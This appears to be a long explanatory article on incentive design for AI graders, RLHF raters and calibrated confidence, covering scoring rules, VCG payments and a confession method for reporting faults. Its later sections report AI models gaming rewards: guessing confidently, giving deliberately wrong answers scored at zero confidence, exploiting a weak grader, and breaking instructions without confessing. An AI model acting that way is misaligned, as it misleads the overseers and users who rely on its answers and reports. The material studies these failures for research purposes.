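Suppose everyone wants 10 but reports 0, and the rule follows unanimous reports, so it chooses 0. If no single participant could change this result by telling the truth, the outcome-rectangular property would require the rule to choose 0 when everyone reports 10 as well. But the rule must then choose 10, so some participant must be able to change the result alone, even when everyone else reports 0. Saijo and colleagues extend this argument along the scale and show that the same person controls the result everywhere, which makes that person a dictator.

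Allowing a rule to accept several outcomes does not help much. A proof shows that any secure rule of this kind sometimes accepts one outcome when another would be better for everyone. A veto rule with a fixed status quo is an example.

Carol and Dan also had single-peaked preferences, so it is the payments that allow the Groves scheme to do what the median cannot.

### What this suggests for AI grading

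Saijo and colleagues studied public decisions, so applying their results to AI grading is an inference. Majority verdicts and median scores are common ways to combine grades, and both can fail the test when each grader's reward depends on the combined result.

Decisions on a fine scale, with a separate reward for each grader, pass the test more easily. A continuous scale alone is not enough, because Carol could manipulate a plain average by reporting −4. The separate reward makes honesty her best strategy because her report changes her own cost in every case.

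A designer can still combine the grades by majority or median. If the designer rewards each report separately, the method of combining reports doesn't affect the incentives, as long as each grader cares only about its reward and not about the final result. This requires some way to score each report on its own.

### When participants can switch together

Later work found the same problem in other settings. In an *allotment* problem, participants divide a fixed amount of something, such as a day's work, and each has an ideal share. Under the *uniform rule*, if they ask for too much in total, everyone gets what they asked for up to a common limit. If they ask for too little in total, everyone gets what they asked for or a common minimum, whichever is larger.

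Suppose Carol wants 0.7 of the work and Dan wants 0.3, but each asks for 0.5 and gets it. If only Carol changed her request, to 0.7, the common limit would be 0.5 and she would still get 0.5. If only Dan changed his, to 0.3, the common minimum would be 0.5 and he would still get 0.5. This is a bad equilibrium, because honest reports would give both exactly what they want.

*Secure implementation in allotment economies* (Bochet and Sakai, 2010) studies which rules pass the test. *Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation* (Bochet and Tumennasan, 2016) describes that result as leaving only *priority rules*, which serve participants in a fixed order. A rule that always divides the work equally also passes, because reports have no effect, but it ignores what participants want.

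Assigning houses or other indivisible objects raises similar difficulties. Suppose two people each own a house and would rather have the other's, and a scheme carries out any exchange that both report wanting. If both say they prefer to stay, the exchange still won't happen if only one of them switches to telling the truth. Bochet and Tumennasan cite largely negative results on secure implementation in problems of this kind.

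In the allotment and housing examples, both participants would gain if they switched to the truth together. Bochet and Tumennasan therefore propose a less demanding target, *coalitional secure implementation*. It requires truth to be a dominant strategy, but a bad equilibrium rules out a scheme only if it is a *strong Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no group can change its reports together so that some members gain and none lose.

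When participants have strict preferences, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness are provably enough for a rule to pass. Rules don't also need the outcome-rectangular property, which majority voting and the median violate. Many rules for assigning houses by exchange then pass. For a large class of efficient allotment rules, everyone is at least as well off under honest reporting as in any bad equilibrium, and someone is better off.

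Majority voting passes this weaker test too, because two of the three graders could switch together and correct the verdict. The second-price auction still fails, because Bob wins the object for free when Ann bids 0 and would not join any group that changed this.

The yes-or-no project can fail for the same reason. Suppose it is worth 5 to Carol and −4 to Dan, so it should go ahead, but Carol reports 0 and Dan reports −6. The scheme rejects it, and Carol would have to pay 6 to reverse the decision. Dan prefers the rejection, so he has no reason to change his report.

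Bochet and Tumennasan justify the weaker target by pointing out that people can often talk before they report, as parents do when choosing schools. Once a group agrees to be honest, no member has a reason to break the agreement, because truth is a dominant strategy for each. AI graders that cannot communicate, or whose training adjusts each one separately, may have no way to switch to honesty together.

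### A slight preference for honesty

A bad equilibrium can also stop being an equilibrium if participants are partially honest. Saporiti (2014), in *Securely Implementable Social Choice Rules with Partially Honest Agents*, models this as a small bonus, ε, that a participant gets from telling the truth. The bonus is part of the participant's own preferences, and the designer could not provide it without knowing the truth.

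Saporiti gives an example with three voters and three options, ordered *x*, *y*, *z* on a scale. Voters 1 and 2 like *x* best and voter 3 likes *z* best, so the median of their true favourites is *x*. If all three vote for *z*, *z* wins and nobody can change the result alone. But with the bonus, voter 1 gains ε by voting honestly for *x*, even though *z* still wins. The votes are then *x*, *z* and *z*, so voter 2 can change the result to *x* by voting honestly too.

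Strategy-proofness alone is enough when everyone is partially honest. Ann prefers to bid her true value of 10 even though she will still lose to Bob's 12. Bob would then pay 10 for an object worth 6 to him, so he would lower his bid and Ann would win. The same reasoning applies to the other failures above.

In the working paper, Saporiti also claims that one partially honest participant is enough, but his own example contradicts this. If only voter 3 is partially honest, it already votes honestly for *z* in the bad equilibrium. Voters 1 and 2 get no bonus for honesty, and neither can change the result alone, so the bad equilibrium remains.

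The number of honest participants also matters when all the graders agree. Suppose five graders see a mistake and only one is partially honest. That grader votes "fail" and the other four vote "pass". If one of the four switched, "pass" would still win by three to two, so none of them has a reason to switch. With two partially honest graders, "pass" would lead by only three to two, and any of the other three could correct the verdict by switching. In general, when an odd number of graders all see the mistake, the partially honest ones must be at most one short of a majority to rule out this outcome.

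One honest participant can be more useful if the designer doesn't require dominant strategies. *Partially-honest Nash implementation* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2020) characterises the rules that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium with at least three participants, knowing only that one or more of them are partially honest.

Saporiti cites laboratory evidence that many people misreport to their own advantage, although a significant number do not tell the most profitable lie and some are fully honest. This evidence supports the assumption for some people but does not cover trained models.

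### When others' information matters

The results so far assume private values, but this assumption fails for graders who are unsure of their own judgement. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) shows which outcome rules a designer can implement in such cases.

In their main example, a group chooses how much of a public good to produce. Each participant *i* has a private signal *θᵢ* between 0 and 1, and the value to it of one more unit is

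*θᵢ* + γ × (the sum of the others' signals).

The number γ measures how much the others' information matters, from 0, where each participant knows its own value, to 1, where everyone's signal matters equally to everyone.

The scheme chooses the best quantity for the reported signals and sets payments that make honesty the unique best choice when everyone else is honest. If the others lie, however, a participant's best report is

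its true signal + γ × (the sum of the others' true signals − the sum of their reports).

Suppose there are three participants, γ is 0.25, and two of them each report 0.2 less than their true signal. The third does best by reporting 0.1 more than its true signal, to offset their error. Truthful reporting is therefore no longer a dominant strategy once γ is above 0.

The scheme can still lead to honest reports if participants reason about each other. With three participants, the other two can each misreport by at most 1, so a sensible participant never misreports by more than 2γ. If everyone knows this, nobody has reason to misreport by more than (2γ)², and after *k* rounds of this reasoning the limit is (2γ)ᵏ. The limit shrinks toward zero only if γ is less than 1/2. After ten rounds, it is below 0.001 when γ is 0.25 and about 0.1 when γ is 0.4.

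For *n* participants the bound is 1/(*n* − 1), so the others' signals together must matter less than a participant's own. Bergemann and Morris call the general requirement the *contraction property*. In the class of problems they study, if this property holds and each participant has a strict incentive to be honest when everyone else is, then every participant reports truthfully whatever it believes about the others' signals, provided that everyone reasons in this way. Both conditions are also necessary for any rule in which every participant's report can make a difference, however complicated the scheme.

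Above the bound, no scheme can reliably distinguish participants with different signals. With three participants and γ equal to 0.5, suppose one has a signal of 0.2 and believes the other two each have signals of 0.8. That participant values a unit at 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1. Another participant has a signal of 0.9 and believes the others each have signals of 0.1, so it also values a unit at 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. Because their preferences are identical, the designer cannot give one of them a reason to choose a report that the other would reject.

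The bound is hard to meet when participants are judging the same fact. Bergemann and Morris work out γ for two participants whose value has a shared part and a personal part, and who see noisy signals of the total. If the shared part, the personal parts and the noise all vary equally, γ is 0.2. If there is no personal part and both signals are equally noisy, γ is 1, the value at which the guarantee fails for two participants.

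Bergemann and Morris conclude that robust implementation is impossible when participants have fully common interests, even though honesty is then each participant's best response to honesty from the others. This suggests a problem for a panel of AI graders that share the goal of a correct verdict and have equally reliable signals. Their shared goal makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but it also makes each grader's best report depend heavily on whether it expects the others to be honest.

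## Raters who want to steer the model

Graders who check a maths solution are all judging the same fact, while people who compare two chatbot answers about immigration may want different things from the model. Each rater then has their own preferences, as the two-step test assumes, so the economic theory applies more directly to them than to a panel of graders. But a rater who wants a particular kind of model also has a reason to lie.

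Developers usually train on such preferences with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters pick the output they prefer from each pair. The developer fits a *reward model* that predicts their choices, then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens pooling many raters' choices to a Borda count, an election in which an option earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival last, and raters who understand how the developer combines their choices have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

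### How exaggeration pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Suppose answers differ in two features, detail and warmth, and a rater's preferences are a weight on each. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Answer A scores 1/2 on each feature. Answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth.

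| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to rater 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Total if rater 1 reports (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, the model learns to give answer A, which has the higher total, and rater 1 gets 1/2. If rater 1 labels pairs as though it disliked warmth, the model learns to give answer B, so rater 1 gets 3/4 and rater 2 gets nothing. A rater can also gain from this kind of lie under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to benefit the worst-off rater.

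One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on mentions of its product and cares about nothing else. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 on product mentions, 0.995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about, and 0 on everything else. If all the raters are honest, A wins by 0.99 to 0.1. But if the eleventh rater claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, B wins by 0.995 to 0.99, and the total true value falls to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case of this form to prove that a single strategic rater can push the total value almost to zero.

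### The price of ruling out lies

They also prove that any strategy-proof training method without payments achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof treats training as an election between possible outputs. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, a strategy-proof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between only two fixed options.

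Suppose one of ten raters decides the output. That rater's favourite is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. The other nine share a favourite that is worth 1 to each of them and 0.99 to the deciding rater. The rule picks the first output, with a total value of about 1, over the second, with a total value of 9.99. A rule that can only choose between two outputs does just as badly if everyone wants a third.

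Choosing the deciding rater by lottery is fairer but no more efficient in the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, *random dictatorship*, as its main example of a strategy-proof way to combine preferences. It also appears to pass the second step of the test, provided each rater has a single best policy. A rater's report matters only if the lottery picks that rater, and then it alone decides the policy, so any lie that changes the result makes the liar worse off. But suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. The lottery always picks someone's favourite, worth about 1 in total, although the shared second choice would be worth 9.9.

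### Taking a median of preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by also assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. The best policy then depends only on the signs of the weights, and it makes each feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative.

Their algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has four steps:

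1. For each rater, find the weights that make the rater's choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a range of weights that very probably includes the ones the rater used.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Since each rater's weights could lie anywhere in the range, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the possible medians that are worst for it, and choose the policy with the best score.

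Suppose three raters' weights on warmth are 1, 0.2 and −0.5. The average is 0.23 and the median is 0.2, so using either one makes the model warmer. If the third rater reports −5 instead, the average drops to −1.27 and makes the model colder, but the median stays at 0.2.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. In practice it has to infer them from a limited number of noisy choices. An error can flip the sign of a weak preference, so a rater might gain by exaggerating it. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, the most a rater can gain is proportional to

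κ√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of pairs each rater compares, and κ is larger when those pairs give little information about some possible policies. Comparing four times as many pairs halves the bound. The exaggeration that remains is harmless, because it reinforces the true sign of the preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so the cost in quality is a mathematical bound and not a measurement. When raters are honest, the average value per rater falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

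√(*d*/*k*) + *ck*√(*d*/*n*),

where *c* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without increasing it, the developer would need each rater to compare four times as many pairs, or eight times as many in total.

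The first term is too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. The proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights approaches the average as long as extreme weights are rare. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically. But suppose two-thirds of raters put a weight of 1 on a feature and one-third put −5 on it. With enough raters, the median settles at 1 and the average at −1. The algorithm then pushes the feature the wrong way, and adding raters doesn't help.

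The algorithm therefore approximately meets the first design target, that truth be dominant. The paper's guarantees do not cover other equilibria, but the two-step test shows that the algorithm cannot meet the second target, that the equilibrium be unique. Because only the sign of each median matters, the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so a unanimous false report can be an equilibrium, as it was with the three graders. Noise in the labels might let a lone honest rater change the result, but this becomes less likely as the number of comparisons grows.

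### Charging for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, use payments instead. They consider groups, such as the departments of a company, that share the cost of adapting one model. Each group *i* reports its size *wᵢ* and a reward model that scores every possible response. The group's value for a trained model, *vᵢ*, is the average score of the responses the model gives. The provider chooses the model *m* that maximises

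*S(m)* = Σ *wᵢvᵢ(m)* − *D(m)*,

where *D* is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. Suppose a group gives every response a positive score but likes some better than others. If it lowers the score of its least favourite response, the trained model gives that response less often, and the group gains no matter what the others report. A group whose lowest score is already zero can't lie this way, but Sun and colleagues show that it can usually gain by changing other scores.

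Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, the family to which the pivotal scheme belongs. Let *S₋ᵢ* be the total *S* without group *i*'s own value, *m* the model trained on everyone's reports and *m₋ᵢ* the model that the provider would have trained without group *i*. The group pays

*pᵢ* = *S₋ᵢ(m₋ᵢ)* − *S₋ᵢ(m)*.

As in the Groves scheme for Carol and Dan, the group pays for the loss it causes the others, which here includes any increase in the penalty. This payment aligns the group's interest with the total *S* that the provider maximises, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. An honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

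For example, suppose there are two groups of size 1 and two possible responses, X and Y, which the starting model gives equally often. Group 1 scores them 1 and 0.5, and group 2 scores them 0.5 and 1. The penalty is half the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If group 2 is honest, group 1 faces these results (rounded):

| Group 1's reported scores for X and Y | How often the model gives X | Value to group 1 | Payment | Value minus payment |
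|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (true) | 50% | 0.750 | 0.060 | 0.690 |
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 0.866 | 0.231 | 0.634 |
| 1 and 1 | 27% | 0.634 | 0 | 0.634 |

Exaggeration gets group 1 a model it likes better, but the payment rises by more than the value.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Meta's Llama-2 7B language model. In one experiment, one group valued harmless answers and the other valued humour. In another, the groups valued different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a model on each group's reward model, blended the trained models in various proportions and let the provider choose among the blends. They then tried two lies, overstating a group's size and shifting its reported scores away from the other group's. Both lies raised the group's value for the chosen model but raised its payment by more, so telling the truth gave the best net result in every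 case shown. The researchers calculated these payoffs, so the experiments confirm that the incentives work as designed but don't show that real groups would respond to them.

Whether the scheme also meets the second target depends on which models the provider can choose. Suppose it can choose any model and uses the KL penalty. Each set of reports then has exactly one best model, so in a Nash equilibrium each group's report must lead to the same model as the truth would. The model depends only on the sum of the groups' scores, weighted by size, and adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change it. Each group's weighted scores must therefore match its true weighted scores up to such an amount. The combined reports then produce the same model and payments as honesty would, so the scheme passes the test. This is an inference from the test, since the theorems of Sun and colleagues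 concern dominance.

The inference does not hold for a short list of candidate models, like the blends in the experiments. Suppose two candidates have equal penalties and are worth 1 and 0.6 to each of two groups, but both groups report values of 0 and 1. The worse model wins by 2 to 0, and it would still win by 1.6 to 1 if one group switched to the truth. A group could at most force a tie, and if the tie gave it the better model, it would pay 1 for something worth 1. Each group does better keeping the worse model, worth 0.6, for free, so this is a bad equilibrium. A longer list of blends would usually reduce the possible loss, as a finer scale did for Carol and Dan.

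### Raters who don't try, or don't know

Both schemes assume that raters know what they want and can report it at no cost. A paid annotator who doesn't care how the model turns out may prefer to click at random. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a 2025 workshop paper, therefore treat effort as part of an annotator's strategy, alongside truthfulness. They propose three conditions for a good scheme:

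- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** As its name suggests, this condition targets equilibria in which annotators report without informing themselves, which are one kind of bad equilibrium.
- **ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility.** This is a form of the requirement that honesty be a best response when others are honest, which is weaker than dominance.
- **Effort Competitiveness.** This condition concerns how much work annotators put in.

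The authors propose a scheme based on agreement between annotators and say only that they "hope to prove" it can meet all three.

Some raters may have no stable preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Incentives for honesty can't correct this, because an annotator may sincerely report a preference that would be different tomorrow.

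### Payments and alliances in practice

Annotators are normally paid for their labels and are not charged for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payment schemes "often impractical" and designed their method to avoid them. Payments are more plausible for organisations that commission a model together, but calculating them takes a lot of computation, because the provider must train an extra model for each group with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main training run requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may owe a group money. Errors in the reward models also weaken the incentive to be honest. If the provider's estimates of a group's scores are off by at most ε, a group of size *w* can gain up to 2*w*ε by lying.

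Neither scheme prevents raters from lying together. Suppose the last example also had a third group with the same preferences as group 1. If all are honest, the model gives X 73% of the time, and each of the two allies gets 0.810 after payment. If both allies report scores of 1 and 0, the model gives X 95% of the time and each ally gets 0.891, because each one's exaggeration makes the other's influence look less harmful. An ally that broke the agreement and told the truth would get 0.907, so the alliance is unstable if its members act separately, but a single organisation registered as both groups would have no reason to break it.

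Under the median rule, raters can trade votes. Suppose three raters put weights of 3, −2 and −2 on warmth and −2, 3 and −2 on humour, and each feature can be set anywhere from −1 to 1. If all three report honestly, the model sets both features to −1, and the first two raters each get a payoff of −1. If those two both claim to want more of both features, the model sets both to 1, and they each get 1. The third rater's payoff falls from 4 to −4, and the total falls from 2 to −2.

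## Scoring reports when every answer can be checked

A developer can often check whether a claim is true, though not whether a rater really prefers a warm answer to a detailed one. A maths problem has a known solution, a program passes or fails its tests, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. If the developer learns the truth about every report and rewards each participant only for its own report, it can make truthful reporting both a dominant strategy and the only Nash equilibrium.

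Rewarding each of the three graders for its own vote also met both targets, but a vote doesn't show how sure the grader is. A grader that is 51% sure of a mistake and one that is 99% sure both vote "fail", and that difference usually matters to a designer who wants to combine the grades or act on them.

### Paying for a stated probability

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the outcome into a reward. The obvious rule, which sets the reward equal to the probability the grader gave to the actual outcome, encourages exaggeration. Suppose a grader believes that a solution is right with probability 0.7. If it states 0.7, its reward is 0.7 when the solution is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, an average of 0.58. If it states 1, its average reward is 0.70.

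Under a *proper scoring rule*, stating one's true belief gives the highest average reward. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other statement gives less. The best-known example uses the squared error, also called the Brier score. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is 1 − (*q* − *x*)². If the grader's true belief is *p*, its average reward is

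1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The grader controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. With a true belief of 0.7, the rewards are:

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The proof that such a scheme meets both targets takes three lines:

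1. Each participant's reward depends only on its own report and the truth, so the others' reports cannot change the average reward it expects from any report.
2. The rule is strictly proper, so stating the true belief earns more on average than any other report. Truth is strictly dominant.
3. In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best response, and truth is the only best response. Universal honesty is therefore the only equilibrium.

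The average here is over the participant's own uncertainty, so the proof also covers graders that are unsure of their judgement, a case the two-step test could not handle.

Misstating a belief by *d* lowers the expected reward by *d*², regardless of the number of graders. A misstatement of 0.01 therefore loses only 0.0001, but the designer can make the loss larger by scaling up every reward by the same factor, which doesn't change the best report. A participant that also cares about the result, like a rater who wants to steer the model, will still lie if the result is worth more to it than the reward it loses.

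### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models do not ask for a probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is partly why models confidently state falsehoods. The usual test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so its dominant strategy is to guess, even when it is very unlikely to be right, rather than admit that it doesn't know.

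The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini and so ranks above it, although o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, makes far fewer errors.

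A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If the penalty is *L*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than 0 only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*. A designer that wants answers only above a confidence of *t* should therefore set

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Average reward for answering when 60% sure | When 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
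| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article.) The designer can get the same behaviour without a penalty by giving *t* points for "I don't know", since answering then has a higher expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*.

Both papers recommend stating the penalty in the question. Otherwise the model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution is best for every grader.

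The 2026 article also shows how the usual grading discourages improvements. The researchers had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the more careful versions lower.

### From a threshold to a probability

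A threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below *t*. Thresholds also proved hard to train on directly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) picked a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. In preliminary runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the abstention rate hardly changed with the stated threshold, and the model abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

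They had more success when they asked the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, and then worked out what it would have earned at every threshold by answering whenever *q* was at least *t*. To keep the rewards bounded, they gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

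- 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if the answer is wrong.

This is the same as giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reaches the same formula by adding a correctness reward to the Brier score.

### When the model also chooses the answer

The reward for correctness is necessary because, unlike a weather forecaster, a model that states its confidence in its own answer can control the event it is predicting. Suppose the only reward is minus the squared error. A model that is 70% sure of its best answer and says so loses 0.21 on average. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, it loses nothing.

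With the extra point for correctness, an honest model averages *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Here that is 0.49, compared with 0 for the deliberate error. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true confidence, as Damani and colleagues prove.

Giving the squared error too much weight relative to the reward for correctness can make deliberate wrong answers score better than honest attempts. If the squared error counts double, an honest model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12, so it would do better to answer wrong on purpose and report zero confidence, which scores 0.

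Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let *f(q)* be the reward for a right answer with confidence *q*, and *g(q)* the reward for a wrong one. Two conditions are enough:

- **The rule is proper.** A higher confidence never lowers *f*, and the slopes satisfy *q* × *f′(q)* = −(1 − *q*) × *g′(q)*. Stating the true probability is then a best choice.
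- **A right answer is worth at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence.** That is, *f* must be at least as large as *g* when *q* is close to 0.

The gap between *f* and *g* never shrinks as confidence rises, so the second condition needs checking only at the lowest confidence. This gap is the rate at which an honest model's average reward grows with its chance of being right. If the squared error is weighted by *k*, then at a confidence of 0, *f* is 1 − *k* and *g* is 0, so *k* can be at most 1. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it fails the second condition even with a point added for correctness, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Giving the logarithm a small weight and limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be solves the problem.

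To see whether training would exploit the weak rewards, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on several datasets. One was a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, with some of the passages removed. The table shows the share of questions that the model then answered correctly:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
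| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

As the theory predicts, doubling the weight on the squared error hurt most on the hard questions, because the model is least likely to get those right. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

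The theory was worse at predicting how far training would go. The doubled weight drove accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but barely affected it on another. Meeting the two conditions did not guarantee good training. One reward that met them cut accuracy on the easy questions in one maths set from 53% to 33%.

### What training with these rewards achieved

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 70%. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the two. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and separately on 15,000 maths problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. In each case, the comparison is with the same model trained on correctness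 alone:

| Study and test | Reward | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.37 | 63.0% |
| | With squared error | 0.03 | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Correctness only | 0.26 | 72.9% |
| | With squared error | 0.10 | 72.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 0.56 | 36.1% |
| | With squared error | 0.18 | 39.5% |

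The two studies measure calibration error slightly differently, so rows should be compared only within each pair. In all three pairs, calibration improved a lot and accuracy changed little.

A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error, but its reports would not help a user decide which answers to trust. A better test is how often a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, this figure rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the reports became informative but were still far from perfect.

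Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the error fell just from 0.37 to 0.34.

Strictly proper rules also differ in how they penalize mistakes. The squared error penalizes being overconfident by 0.2 as much as being underconfident by 0.2. Tan and colleagues compared it with rules that have the same best report but penalize one kind of mistake more than the other. Models were generally more overconfident under rules that penalized overconfidence less, so a designer can choose a rule based on which mistake does more harm.

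Calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. On six datasets unlike the training data, the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. It also sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers. All these tests had answer keys, so they cannot show whether the honesty carries over to questions that nobody can check.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

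A confidence score reports only how likely an answer is to be right. A developer may also want to know whether the model ignored an instruction or took a shortcut that the grader missed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report such failures. After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks it for a confession, which lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

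The separation matters because a model that admitted a fault would otherwise lose reward. Suppose a shortcut earns the main answer a reward of 1, and an honest confession earns 0.5. If the developer took back the first reward whenever the model confessed, it would get 0.5 for confessing and 1 for hiding the shortcut. When the rewards are separate, it gets 1.5 for confessing. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep what it gained from the bad behaviour.

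Separation also removes the incentive for deliberate errors. When squared error was the only reward, it reinforced the choice of answer as well as accurate confidence, so a model could gain by giving a wrong answer that was easy to judge. OpenAI applies the honesty reward only to the confession, so that reward does not reinforce bad answers that are easy to confess.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all cases, not only those in which the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one fault in nine.

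In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions of the model being trained. The trained model learned to exploit the weak grader in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all its failures to comply.

These results do not follow from the proof for proper scoring rules, because the confession's grader usually does not know the truth. If the developer could tell that the model had broken a rule, it could penalise the violation directly. OpenAI instead assumes that giving a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier than inventing a false one that convinces the grader. This assumption may not hold for a model that is good enough at inventing false accounts.

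The method failed mostly when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not notice its mistake. An honesty reward cannot make a model report a fault it doesn't know about. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The three-line proof assumes that the designer checks every report accurately, that no report affects the event, and that each participant's reward does not depend on the others' reports.

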